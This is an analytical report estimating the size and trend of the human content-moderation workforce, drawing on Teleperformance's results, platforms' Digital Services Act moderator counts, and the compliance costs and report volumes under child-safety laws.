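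TP's new forecast allows for a worse result. For total revenue to fall by 3.5% in the fourth quarter while the rest of the group kept growing by 2%, trust and safety revenue would have to fall by more than half. TP's warning about the wider sector suggests that it also expects slower growth in the rest of the group, so the fall in trust and safety may be smaller.

### Automation, competition and cheaper countries

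TP's admission that automation is reducing its volumes is stronger evidence than a similar claim from a company that sells moderation software, because TP has little reason to exaggerate automation. Investors who believe that software can replace moderators may conclude that it can also replace TP's customer service staff, and customer service is a much larger part of the business. TP has also spent two years trying to persuade investors that AI is an opportunity.

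TP has not separated the effect of automation from that of competition, however. Work that TP loses to a rival stays in the industry. Competition can also force TP to charge less for the same work, which would reduce its revenue but not the number of posts that people review. In its first-quarter statement, TP reported growing pressure on prices, particularly for simpler services, and said it had turned down or ended some work that was not profitable enough.

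Moving work to cheaper countries has a similar effect. TP said that offshoring reduces its revenue growth but improves its profit margin, because its costs fall proportionally more than the prices clients pay. At the rates quoted earlier in this report, moving an hour of moderation from the United States ($50) to Kenya ($12.50) would cut the revenue from it by 75%, although the amount of review would stay the same. TP lists offshoring separately from the decline in trust and safety, but it does not state how much of its moderation has moved.

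The fall in revenue is therefore only a rough guide to job losses. A loss of €77 million a quarter is about €308 million a year, or $360 million at the exchange rate TP used for the first half of 2026. If all of it came from fewer hours of review, and each reviewer worked 2,000 hours a year, the loss would equal about 3,600 full-time jobs at $50 an hour or about 14,400 at $12.50. If lower prices or offshoring caused part of the loss, fewer jobs would have been lost.

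TP's profits are even less informative about its reviewers. When it cut its revenue forecast, the company kept its full-year operating margin target of around 14.6% before one-off items. It had expanded a programme to cut costs, partly by using AI in its own operations, and recorded €109 million of restructuring costs in the first half. By cutting costs, an outsourcer can protect its margin while its workforce shrinks.

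### Data services as a replacement

TP presents data services for AI as one of its main sources of growth. In June 2025 it bought Agents Only, a crowdsourcing platform that gives it access to people who label data on demand. In the first half of 2026 its data services grew at a strong double-digit rate, which TP attributed to clients' demand for people to help develop AI models.

A high growth rate does not make up for a large loss if the business is small, and TP described the growth in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific as coming from a low base. Trust and safety appears to have lost €77 million in the third quarter. To replace that, a business growing by 25% a year would need to have earned about €308 million in the same quarter of 2025, which is more than trust and safety itself earned. The rest of Core Services, including customer service and back-office work, added only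 about €57 million.

The number of AI projects is no better a measure. TP had about 1,400 at the end of September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but ABC Bourse noted that their financial contribution was still unclear. Many are unrelated to content review. In 2025, for example, a logistics company bought tools for scheduling, invoicing and translation.

### Dependence on a few large clients

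A few companies own most of the platforms with a very large volume of posts, so one client's decision can change a supplier's revenue. TP, for example, lost a large contract in another line of work, handling visa applications. Its accounts show that like-for-like growth in 2025 was 1.0%, and would have been 2.4% without that loss, a difference of roughly €145 million. TP has about 1,500 large clients, so losing any one of them should matter less to it than to a smaller outsourcer.

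Moderation contracts can be even larger. Facebook paid Accenture $500 million a year, according to the investigation that The Irish Times reprinted. TP attributed its estimated loss of $360 million a year to a continuing trend towards automation. Losing one contract the size of Accenture's would more than explain that loss, but TP had been open about losing the visa contract, so it would probably have mentioned losing a comparable moderation contract. A large client could also have reduced its orders gradually without leaving.

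A client that moves to fewer suppliers can raise one outsourcer's revenue and end another's without changing the total amount of review. TP told investors in April that some clients were moving their work to larger, more stable partners, which ought to favour TP. But a client may also want less outside help altogether, as Meta did when it decided to use fewer vendors. One supplier's revenue can't show which of these has happened.

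Under IFRS 8, the international standard on segment reporting, a company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but it need not name the customer. TP's trust and safety work came to about 10% of its revenue in total, so a client could reach the threshold through moderation alone only by buying nearly all of that work. A contract of the same size could easily exceed the threshold at a smaller outsourcer, so dependence on one platform is easier to see in the accounts of smaller companies than in those of the largest suppliers.

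TP does not usually name its clients. In its statements it describes the visa contract only as "significant", but during the August 2025 call Rigaudy referred to it as the "UKVI contract", meaning UK Visas and Immigration. Investors have had no similar indication of which clients cut their moderation orders. The trust and safety line serves technology clients, and TP reported less activity in the technology sector in the Americas in 2025, but that activity also includes customer service for those companies.

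### Bundled lines and private companies

Other outsourcers divide their business differently, so they are hard to compare with TP. TaskUs reports moderation and labelling separately, so if a client ordered less moderation and more labelling, one line would shrink and the other would grow. In a line defined as TP's was in the interview, the two changes could cancel out. TaskUs's trust and safety line also includes fraud work, so it could grow while moderation shrank.

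In TP's August 2025 call, Thomas Mackenbrock, then deputy chief executive, said that data services were "unfortunately here subsumed into other", together with consulting, technology and analytics. Analysts could see that this group of services was growing strongly, but not how much of the growth came from people labelling data.

Concentrix, an American competitor of TP, also lowered its outlook in 2026. TP's shares fell by 3.22% in response, according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance : TP sous pression*, which shows that investors expect the same pressures to affect both companies. Concentrix's outlook covers its whole business, including customer service, so the cut is not evidence of a fall in moderation. Moderation is even harder to identify in the results of a consulting firm such as Accenture, where a contract worth $500 million a year is one of many large ones.

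Private companies, including Sama and many of the subcontractors and staffing agencies that employ reviewers, are a further gap. Specialist labelling firms such as Scale AI could be gaining work while listed outsourcers lose it. Adding up the revenue of every company in a subcontracting chain would also count the same work more than once. If a platform pays an outsourcer $100 and the outsourcer pays $60 of that to a subcontractor, their accounts together show $160 of revenue, although the platform spent only $100.

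## What platforms disclose about their reviewers

A platform can count the people who review its content, whichever company employs them, so its head count avoids the double counting that comes from adding up suppliers' revenue. EU law has required the largest platforms to publish these counts since 2023. Platforms count in different ways, and several have changed their method, but TikTok, Meta and X have all reported large falls in reviewer numbers.

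### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes the act's requirement that these companies also state their human resources for moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", along with the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Smaller services don't have to publish staff numbers.

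Until 2025 each platform chose its own format, and reporting periods differed. Since 1 July 2025 the Commission has required standard machine-readable templates, with the same half-year periods for all the largest platforms. Platforms must list in-house and external moderators separately, and can count a moderator under a language only if that person has at least level B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale. The first reports in this format appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025.

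*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked these reports for eight social media platforms and found errors or omissions in all of them. Some affected the staff figures. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. TikTok used country codes in place of language codes for seven languages. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

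The templates also leave out working hours. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, points out that someone who moderates for a few hours a month can count the same as a full-time reviewer. A platform could therefore cut its reviewers' hours and still report the same number of people.

### TikTok's count has fallen by 41%

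TikTok reports how many people moderate its content in the EU, so its figures are among the easiest to follow over time. In October 2024 it reported 6,354 moderators for the first half of that year, up from 6,287 at the end of 2023, according to Kroet in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. It had 3,674 in the second half of 2025 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication Social Media Today.

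| Period | Moderators for the EU | Monthly EU users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9m | 46 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 150m | 42 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178.3m | 21 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189m | 20 |

TikTok reported the first row's user figure in October 2023. If it had kept 42 moderators per million users, it would have needed about 8,000 in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as it had.

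The cuts were uneven. TikTok's English-speaking moderators fell 12%, from 1,498 in the first half of 2024 to 1,321 in the second half of 2025, while its German speakers fell 39%, from 597 to 366. The largest fall seems to have been among moderators who review profiles and photos and need no particular language. TikTok had 1,508 of them in the first half of 2024. For the second half of 2025, subtracting its counts for each EU language from its total number of moderators leaves only 472. This is a rough minimum for the group, because a moderator who speaks two languages may be subtracted twice.

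The stricter language standard can't explain much of the fall, because it could move someone out of the German count but that person would still belong in the total. TikTok's language counts were also already falling before the templates took effect. They add up to about 5,950 in the report for the end of 2023 and about 4,360 in the second half of 2024, compared with 3,200 a year later.

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 6.1 million come to about 13 per moderator per working day, so moderators who review hundreds of items a shift must spend most of their time on decisions that don't end in a removal. Some of that work is handling appeals, including appeals against decisions made by software. In the second half of 2025, EU users sent TikTok 2.5 million complaints a month about its moderation, or more than 30 per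 moderator per working day, and TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of cases.

### Meta's count depends on Spanish and Portuguese

Meta reported 7,704 moderators for Facebook and Instagram together in the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today, Meta's next report gave about 5,900, a fall of 23% in half a year. The publication suggests that the drop may be part of Meta's plan to replace reviewers with AI.

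Many of these people don't work on European posts. In the second half of 2025 Meta counted 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers, together more than 60% of its total. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a European network of groups that monitor online hate, notes that Meta also uses reviewers of these languages outside the EU, most likely because of its Latin American users. Without the two languages, Meta had about 2,900 moderators, fewer than TikTok. If the cuts in 2026 fell mostly on Spanish- and Portuguese-language reviewers, European users may have seen little change.

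Meta's reports from before 2025 are not directly comparable with the later ones. *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), published by the same Danish centre under its English name, the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, lists Meta's moderators by language in early 2024. The figures add up to about 1,280, including 147 Spanish speakers. In the February 2025 report they add up to about 7,750, including 3,110 Spanish speakers. Meta almost certainly changed its method, since it also later raised its figure for Danish speakers in late 2023 from 6 to 25. Comparing only the first and last reports would make it look as if Meta had more than quadrupled its staff.

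The sum of Meta's reviewer counts by language hardly changed between February 2025 and the end of that year. But Meta relaxed its rules in early 2025, and the Danish study cites research by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta moderated 74% less content on Instagram in the EU during the year. Staff numbers can evidently lag well behind a change in how much content is moderated. Meta may have needed time to end contracts with outsourcers, or its reviewers may have spent less of their time on the material that it stopped removing.

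### The other platforms

YouTube doesn't publish a total number of moderators. For the second half of 2025, adding its counts for individual languages (6,324) to its 6,024 language-agnostic moderators gives about 12,300. The true number is probably lower because some moderators speak more than one language. The same calculation for the second half of 2024 gives about 12,100, so YouTube's workforce seems to have been stable while TikTok's was shrinking. YouTube's English count for early 2024 was much higher, at 17,507, but it may have included the people YouTube now lists as language-agnostic, so it isn't good evidence of a large cut.

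X reported 1,849 moderators in early 2024, 1,275 for April to September 2025, and 1,059 in the standard template for the second half of 2025, a fall of 43% in under two years. The first two figures cover X's worldwide team because, as its *DSA Transparency Report* explains, the company has no moderators who work only on EU matters. About a third of the team reported for April to September 2025 had been in their current role for less than a year, so X was still filling posts while its team shrank. X's breakdown of that team by time in role adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the total it gives.

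The smaller teams grew or stayed about the same size. LinkedIn's count of English-speaking moderators rose from 1,152 in early 2024 to 1,460 in the second half of 2025. Pinterest's rose from 365 to 424 over the same period, while Snapchat's fell from 1,148 to 1,123.

| Company, second half of 2025 | Moderators | Sum of its language counts | EU languages covered, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 7,704 | 7,815 | 23 |
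| TikTok | 3,674 | 3,202 | 22 |
| YouTube | no total | 6,324 | 23 |
| LinkedIn | 1,460 | 1,592 | 12 |
| Snapchat | 1,430 | 1,939 | 13 |
| X | 1,059 | 1,239 | 9 |
| Pinterest | 424 | 497 | 8 |

Adding up reviewers by language can distort a platform's total, as the first two columns of figures show. It would overstate Snapchat's team by 36%. The overstatement for Meta is small because Meta lists under English only the 4% of its reviewers who work exclusively in it, though it treats all of them as proficient in English. Snapchat replaced its February report with a second version in April 2026, so published counts can be provisional.

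### Gaps in language coverage

No company has moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Only X and YouTube report any for Irish, with four between them, and only Meta reports one for Maltese. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have no Danish speakers. TikTok cut its Danish speakers from 27 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, although the Danish centre estimates that children aged 8 to 17 account for 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on the app. Snapchat raised its number from 15 to 56.

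The preprint *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined platforms' reports from 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language. About 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language, compared with about 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat. X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, though its users posted 78 times as much in Italian.

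Hiring reviewers for the missing languages would add little to the industry's size. The seven companies in the table above have 58 gaps between them, counting one for each official language a company does not cover. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once leave is included. Covering every gap this way would take about 290 people, roughly 1% of the moderators these companies report.

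*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculated how many hateful posts X's moderators could have reviewed with the staff it reported for August to October 2023. Assuming that moderators spend 31% of their effort on hate speech, that each reviews 100 posts an hour and that three people check every post, they could have seen about 25% of hateful posts in German and 1% of those in Spanish. X would have needed thousands of moderators for English before coverage rose much. Requiring three reviews per post triples the work, but even with one review X could have covered only a small share of the Spanish posts. Platforms could use many more reviewers than they pay for, so the size of the workforce depends more on their budgets and legal duties than on the amount of harmful material.

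### Worldwide totals

Meta's worldwide count of reviewers is much larger than its EU count. Meta says that about 40,000 people work on safety and security, of whom about 15,000 review content, according to a Social Media Today article on the reports of early 2024. The 15,000 include full-time employees, contractors and outsourced staff. Using the 40,000 total as the number of reviewers would overstate it nearly threefold.

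Facebook gave the same figure of 15,000 in 2021. Meta is probably repeating a round number that it rarely updates, though it may have kept its reviewing staff constant for years. The EU counts are more useful for measuring change because Meta has to publish new ones every six months.

If Meta still had 15,000 reviewers at the end of 2025, its EU count included about half of them. The other 7,300 or so would have covered languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, as well as English posts from outside the EU.

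TikTok's worldwide figure of "thousands" of safety professionals is too vague to use, but its EU data allow a rough estimate of its reviewers elsewhere. Social Media Today puts TikTok's users at 200 million in the United States, 30 million in the UK, 228 million in South America and 460 million in the Asia-Pacific region. If TikTok had as many moderators per user in these places as in the EU, it would have another 18,000 moderators. This estimate is probably too high, because the DSA gives TikTok a reason to staff the EU more generously than other regions.

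### An estimate from spending

Dividing spending on moderation services by an outsourcer's revenue per worker gives an independent estimate of the number of moderators. Both inputs are uncertain. Market Glass's figures imply spending of about $4.3 billion in 2025, and Global Info Research's imply $9.1 billion.

TaskUs had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2025 and 65,500 employees at the end of the year, or about $18,000 per employee. That average includes customer service, and more than half of the staff are in the Philippines. The moderation business that Cognizant left had at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs, or about $40,000 per job. Facebook paid Accenture $500 million a year, and Accenture supplied more than 5,000 of its reviewers, so Facebook paid at most $100,000 per reviewer.

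| Revenue per worker | Workers if services are $4.3bn | Workers if services are $9.1bn |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 (TaskUs) | 239,000 | 506,000 |
| $40,000 (Cognizant) | 108,000 | 228,000 |
| $100,000 (Accenture) | 43,000 | 91,000 |

The results differ by a factor of twelve. The Accenture figure reflects American rates, so it is too high for an industry that does much of its work in Asia and Africa. The Cognizant figure comes from actual moderation contracts, but it dates from 2019 and includes some work done in the United States. The TaskUs figure is recent but covers other kinds of work. A range of about 100,000 to 240,000 workers is therefore reasonable if Market Glass is right about services, and about twice that if Global Info Research is right.

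The disclosed totals are much lower than the estimate. The seven companies in the earlier table had at most about 28,000 moderators in the second half of 2025, including the 12,300 calculated for YouTube. Replacing Meta's EU count with its worldwide count of 15,000 raises the total to about 35,000. Some of these moderators are the platforms' own employees, so the number comparable to the estimate is even lower.

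Several things could explain the gap:

- **Languages.** YouTube's figure counts some people more than once. If its overlap were as large as Snapchat's, its total would be about 10,700, which would widen the gap by 1,600.
- **Countries outside the EU.** The disclosed totals leave out most of TikTok's reviewers elsewhere. Adding the 18,000 calculated above would bring the total to about 53,000.
- **Other platforms.** Small social networks, dating apps and games have no duty to publish staff numbers. Amazon, Temu and Pornhub do, but the 35,000 covers only social media.
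- **China.** Chinese platforms that don't operate in the EU publish nothing under the DSA, while market reports give the Asia-Pacific region about 43% of the moderation market. Removing that share from Market Glass's services figure would cut the estimate from 108,000 to about 61,000 at Cognizant's revenue per worker. This removes too much, since India, Japan and the Philippines are also in the region.
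- **Other work.** Spending on services also pays for work other than reviewing, which makes the estimate of reviewers too high.

After the corrections for TikTok and the Asia-Pacific region, the disclosed total is 53,000 and the lower estimate is 61,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the corrections are crude, and using Global Info Research's figure instead would still leave a large gap. But it does suggest that the large international platforms could plausibly have reviewers in the high tens of thousands. The number worldwide, including China and smaller services, is probably well above 100,000.

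The estimate is too coarse to show whether the industry is growing. Since early 2024, TikTok, Meta and X have reported about 5,200 fewer moderators between them, about 5% of the 108,000 workers in the middle row of the table. Growth among other clients could offset a loss of that size. If services spending grew by 12.5% a year, as Market Glass forecasts, and revenue per worker stayed the same, outsourcers would need about 13,000 more workers each year. The platforms with rising counts, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, together added only about 630 people over periods of one to two years, so most of the forecast growth would have to come from clients that publish no head counts, from other services or from higher prices.

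## Child-safety law and the demand for reviewers

TikTok, Meta and X reported fewer moderators while new child-safety duties were taking effect, although market researchers list regulation among the reasons they expect the industry to grow. A law creates work for reviewers only if it requires decisions that companies can't or won't leave to software, and most child-safety laws let companies choose between software and people. The UK government expected extra moderation to be the largest cost of its Online Safety Act. The estimated amount would pay for only a few thousand reviewers at British wages, and the government did not assume that platforms would spend it all on people.

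### Which duties need a person

| Law | When it applies | Tasks that call for judgement | Tasks for software or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, children's duties | From 25 July 2025 | Borderline posts, complaints | Age checks, changes to recommendations |
| EU Digital Services Act, protection of minors | From August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others | Appeals, borderline posts | Private accounts by default, age checks |
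| Australia's minimum age for social media | From 10 December 2025 | Disputes about a user's age | Age estimation, closing accounts |
| US Take It Down Act, 48-hour removal | From 19 May 2026 | Checking requests | Finding copies of a reported image |
| US duty to report CSAM | Long-standing, widened in 2024 | New images, grooming, trafficking | Matching known images |
| EU rules on voluntary scanning of messages | Lapsed on 3 April 2026, restored in July 2026 until 3 April 2028 | Confirming new material and grooming | Matching known images |

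The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom says services had until April 2025 to assess whether children were likely to use them. Global Relay, a compliance company, counts roughly 70 recommended measures in Ofcom's children's code, including some on moderation, reporting and complaints.

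A platform can meet some of these duties without extra review, for example by checking users' ages with software or by not recommending certain posts to children's accounts. Other duties involve judgement, and the platform may have to decide whether a post about an eating disorder promotes it or describes recovery, or whether to restore a post after its author complains. The act does not require a person to make either decision.

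Ofcom has also drafted a rule on intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Services with a medium or high risk of this abuse would use hash matching to block known images. In a memorandum on the draft, the UK government notes that this does not require people to review every upload.

Under the DSA, platforms that minors can use must take proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deal largely with design and age checks. The DSA's rules on appeals probably create more work for reviewers. When a user contests a moderation decision, qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform cannot rely on software alone. This rule covers TikTok's 2.5 million complaints a month, although staff may not have to decide each case themselves. The appeals rules apply to every kind of post, so only part of this work comes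 from protecting children.

Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Software can do most of the age checking by estimating a user's age from a face scan or from how the person uses the account. People may handle disputes when the software mistakes an adult for a child. This work should shrink after the first wave of checks, because platforms don't need to check an account's age every day, whereas new posts arrive constantly. The law could also reduce demand for moderators, because platforms with fewer children would have fewer posts by children to review.

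The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours after the person shown reports that it was posted without consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which software can find. Checking whether a request is genuine takes judgement, but the act gives platforms little reason to check carefully. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a late removal can lead to action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Removing whatever people report may be the cheapest way to comply.

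The volume of requests is also modest by moderation standards. NCMEC runs a separate free service, also called Take It Down, for people whose intimate images date from before they were 18. NCMEC says it received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering 273,000 images and videos. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each file, the year's total would take about 11 full-time reviewers. Requests from adults under the new act would add to this, but even a hundred times as many files would need only about 1,100 reviewers.

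The REPORT Act of 2024 also required US companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement to NCMEC, as well as CSAM. Online enticement means contacting a child over the internet to commit a sexual offence. It usually takes place in conversations, which platforms can't check against a list of known ones. Software can flag suspicious patterns, but a person may need to read the messages to tell grooming from an ordinary exchange.

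### Voluntary scanning and the 2026 gap

Some email and messaging companies scan private messages for CSAM, although no EU law requires it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so from 2021 these companies relied on a temporary exemption. The European Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March 2026, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026).

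Parliament backed a narrower version on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), and the member states adopted it two weeks later. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* describes it as a temporary measure while negotiations on a permanent law continue. The exemption still excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

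The exemption requires human review more explicitly than any other law in the table. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a company may not report grooming or newly found abuse material until a person has confirmed it. Companies can report known images, which match a hash, without this confirmation. The 2021 exemption had the same requirement, so restoring it created no new demand for reviewers.

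The requirement also applies only to companies that choose to scan. A company that finds human review too expensive can scan only for known images or stop scanning. Requiring people to check each new case could therefore reduce the amount of material that reaches reviewers.

The gap between April and July is a rough test of how much the legal basis for scanning matters. Before the exemption lapsed, Germany's federal police, the BKA, warned of a drastic fall in reports. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found from official answers that the number fell only slightly. The BKA still received more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. It said that monthly figures often vary widely and that it could not link the fall to the end of the exemption.

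Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, and they relied on other legal grounds, such as the DSA or their own terms of service. The German figures suggest that losing the exemption hardly changed the number of cases reviewers saw, but they don't show what would happen if the companies stopped scanning.

The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, claimed that as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing during the gap. That would be about 20 million a year, nearly as many as the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received worldwide in 2025. The figure looks more like an estimate of all daily reports worldwide than of those lost in the EU.

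### How many reports there are

Reports to NCMEC rose from 16.9 million in 2019 to 21.7 million in 2020 and 29.1 million in 2021, according to *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment of that law. The 2025 total was close to that of 2020. NCMEC began to let companies combine related reports in 2024, which lowers the count, so the number of files is a better guide to the workload. The number of files fell 11%, from 69.1 million in 2019 to 61.8 million in 2025.

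Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. About 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Once analysts have labelled a file, NCMEC's software recognises later copies, so its staff see fewer duplicates. Five companies submitted more than three-quarters of all reports.

The REPORT Act is the best example of a child-safety law that increased the amount of material needing judgement. Reports of online enticement rose 158% to 1.4 million in 2025, and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the Act's new duty to report these offences. The increases therefore partly reflect offences that companies already knew about but did not report.

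Even so, these volumes translate into few jobs:

- **Images and videos.** Looking once at each of the 21.2 million unique files, at a minute a file, would take about 180 full-time reviewers working 2,000 hours a year.
- **Enticement.** There were about 860,000 more enticement reports in 2025 than in 2024. At ten minutes each, they would take about 70 more reviewers.
- **Cases that nobody reports.** Reviewers also examine material that turns out to be lawful. If they looked at ten cases for each one they reported, the two groups of work together would need about 2,500 people.

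The review times are guesses, and long videos or complicated conversations would take longer. But the total would have to be many times larger to matter much to an industry that probably employs well over 100,000 people.

NCMEC linked 1.5 million reports, or 7% of the 2025 total, to generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number at "more than 400,000". The lower figure almost certainly excludes the more than 1.1 million reports that Amazon's AI division submitted of possible CSAM in AI training data. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims.

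Without Amazon's reports, the AI-linked share falls to about 2%. About 182,000 reports, less than 1% of the total, involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. In about 200,000 others, the reporting company indicated a link with AI but gave too little information to explain it. AI-linked reports still grew from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025.

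AI-generated images create more work for reviewers than their share of reports suggests, because a new image has no match on a hash list. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. According to CADE, the European Commission found that reports of newly created abuse material had risen more than 200-fold in three years, and named misuse of AI as one cause. Under the EU exemption, a person must confirm each new case before a company reports it.

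### What governments expected compliance to cost

The UK government's estimates are the most detailed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected extra content moderation under the Online Safety Act to cost businesses £1.34–2.50 billion over ten years, with a central estimate of £1.92 billion, about two-thirds of the act's total expected cost. It expected age checks to cost £18–92 million.

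The department noted that the act does not itself require more moderation, and that platforms might add moderators, buy automated systems or do both. Platforms could not say what they would spend until Ofcom had written its codes, so the estimate was only a rough guide to scale.

The estimate also barely changed when the law did. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *The Online Safety Bill* (2022) estimated that extra moderation would cost £1.32–2.49 billion. Parliament then removed the largest platforms' duty to assess legal content harmful to adults, and strengthened the rules on age checks. The government still used broadly the same method for moderation, because nobody had challenged the earlier figures. An estimate built up from the hours each duty requires would probably have changed more.

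The figures are present values, which count a pound spent in a later year as worth less than one spent now. To convert the central estimate into an equal amount each year, one divides it by the sum of the yearly discount factors. At the government's discount rate of 3.5%, with the first year undiscounted, this gives:

1,920 ÷ (1 + 1/1.035 + … + 1/1.035⁹) = 1,920 ÷ 8.61 ≈ £223 million a year

Ofcom's *Volume 5 Annexes* (2025), the economic analysis for its children's codes, estimates that a moderator costs £38,430 to £76,860 a year. Ofcom took median UK earnings for an occupational group that includes moderators, added 22% for costs such as employers' tax, and doubled the result for its upper figure. The group also includes database administrators, so its median earnings may be too high for moderators.

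| Annual cost of a reviewer | Basis | Reviewers that £223 million would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| £76,860 | Ofcom's upper estimate | 2,900 |
| £38,430 | Ofcom's lower estimate | 5,800 |
| About £19,200 | The $12.50 an hour that Sama charged for work in Kenya | 11,600 |

The last row assumes 2,000 hours a year and $1.30 to the pound. Ofcom acknowledges that services may outsource work to countries with lower pay, in which case its range overstates their costs. Adjusting the government's 2019 prices for inflation would raise all three numbers somewhat, while spending part of the money on software would lower them.

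At the same exchange rate, £223 million is about $290 million, or 7% of the 2025 market for moderation services by Market Glass's estimate and 3% by Global Info Research's. The act would raise the yearly cost once, after which it would stay largely the same. Market Glass forecasts that services will grow by 12.5% every year, so the act could account for at most about half of one year's growth.

Several laws together could have a larger effect. The EU has nearly seven times the UK's population, so matching the UK's spending per person would take about $1.9 billion a year, a large part of the services market. There is no sign in platforms' staff figures that the DSA has caused spending on this scale. A platform can also use the same software and many of the same reviewers to comply with several laws, so the cost should not rise in proportion to the number of countries.

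Revealing Reality's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) is a study for the government of what compliance would cost organisations. The department cites its finding that some organisations thought the regulation was unlikely to add much to their costs, because users, advertisers and competition already pushed them to moderate. Existing spending ranged from less than £1,000 on the smallest services to more than £1 billion on the largest. The department expected the act to cover 25,100 UK organisations. About 97% of them had low or medium risk, and few of those would need a team of reviewers.

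Age checks are cheap by comparison. Ofcom assumed that each user would need only one check, at a price of 5p to 30p. A service with a million UK users would therefore pay £50,000 to £300,000, about the annual cost of one to eight moderators on Ofcom's lower wage. If age checks let a platform keep children away from a whole category of posts, the platform may not need people to judge which of those posts are suitable for children.

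The cost of reporting child abuse falls mostly on the state. The government estimated that sending reports to the National Crime Agency would cost businesses about £0.1 million over ten years, and that handling them would cost the government about £10.8 million. The estimate included only part of the cost to businesses, but the full cost would have to be many times higher to equal the government's.

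### Enforcement so far

Ofcom has fined several companies for lacking age checks. In September 2026 it fined Xgroovy £700,000 for failing to keep children from pornography, plus £30,000 for answering a request for information late, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Another pornography provider, First Time Videos, paid an £80,000 fine and blocked UK users. Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub's age checks in the same month.

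These cases push companies to pay age-check suppliers or leave the UK market rather than hire moderators. First Time Videos published the content itself, so it had no user posts to review. A fine for failing to act on reported posts, or for answering appeals too slowly, would give platforms a stronger reason to employ reviewers.

In July 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings setting out its objections to TikTok's protection of minors. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, TikTok may have to change its service, but the Commission could accept changes to design or age checks that need few additional reviewers.

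### Legal dates and head counts

If child-safety duties increased hiring, reviewer numbers should have risen around the dates when the duties began to apply. The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. TikTok's EU reviewer count barely changed at first and later fell by about two-fifths, and X's review team also shrank. But companies may have hired reviewers before then to prepare for the law, and the published figures would not show this because the DSA was the first law to require them.

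In August 2025, weeks after the UK children's duties took effect, TikTok announced plans to cut moderators in London, move work to other European offices and outside suppliers, and use more AI. It must have started planning the cuts before the duties applied, so the timing does not suggest that the law caused them. However, Ofcom had published its children's codes in April, and TikTok evidently did not think it needed the London team to comply.

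The announcement is weaker evidence about the total number of reviewers. The act protects users in the UK wherever the reviewers work, and TikTok can find English speakers in many countries where wages are lower, so the work may have moved there.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied in full from January 2018, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Facebook opened a review centre in Essen in late 2017, adding to its existing one in Berlin. The UK government's assessment cites a report that Facebook employed 186 additional moderators in response to the law.

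Germany's NetzDG favoured local hiring because it set a short deadline for each complaint and required reviewers to judge posts under German criminal law. Reviewers also had to understand German, and fewer people in low-wage countries speak German than English. The UK children's duties have no comparable 24-hour limit, and English-language review is easier to move abroad.

The effect was still small. The 186 moderators equal about 1% of the 15,000 reviewers that Facebook later reported worldwide. The German centres employed more than 186 people, but they also enforced Facebook's own rules, so counting all their staff would overstate the law's effect.

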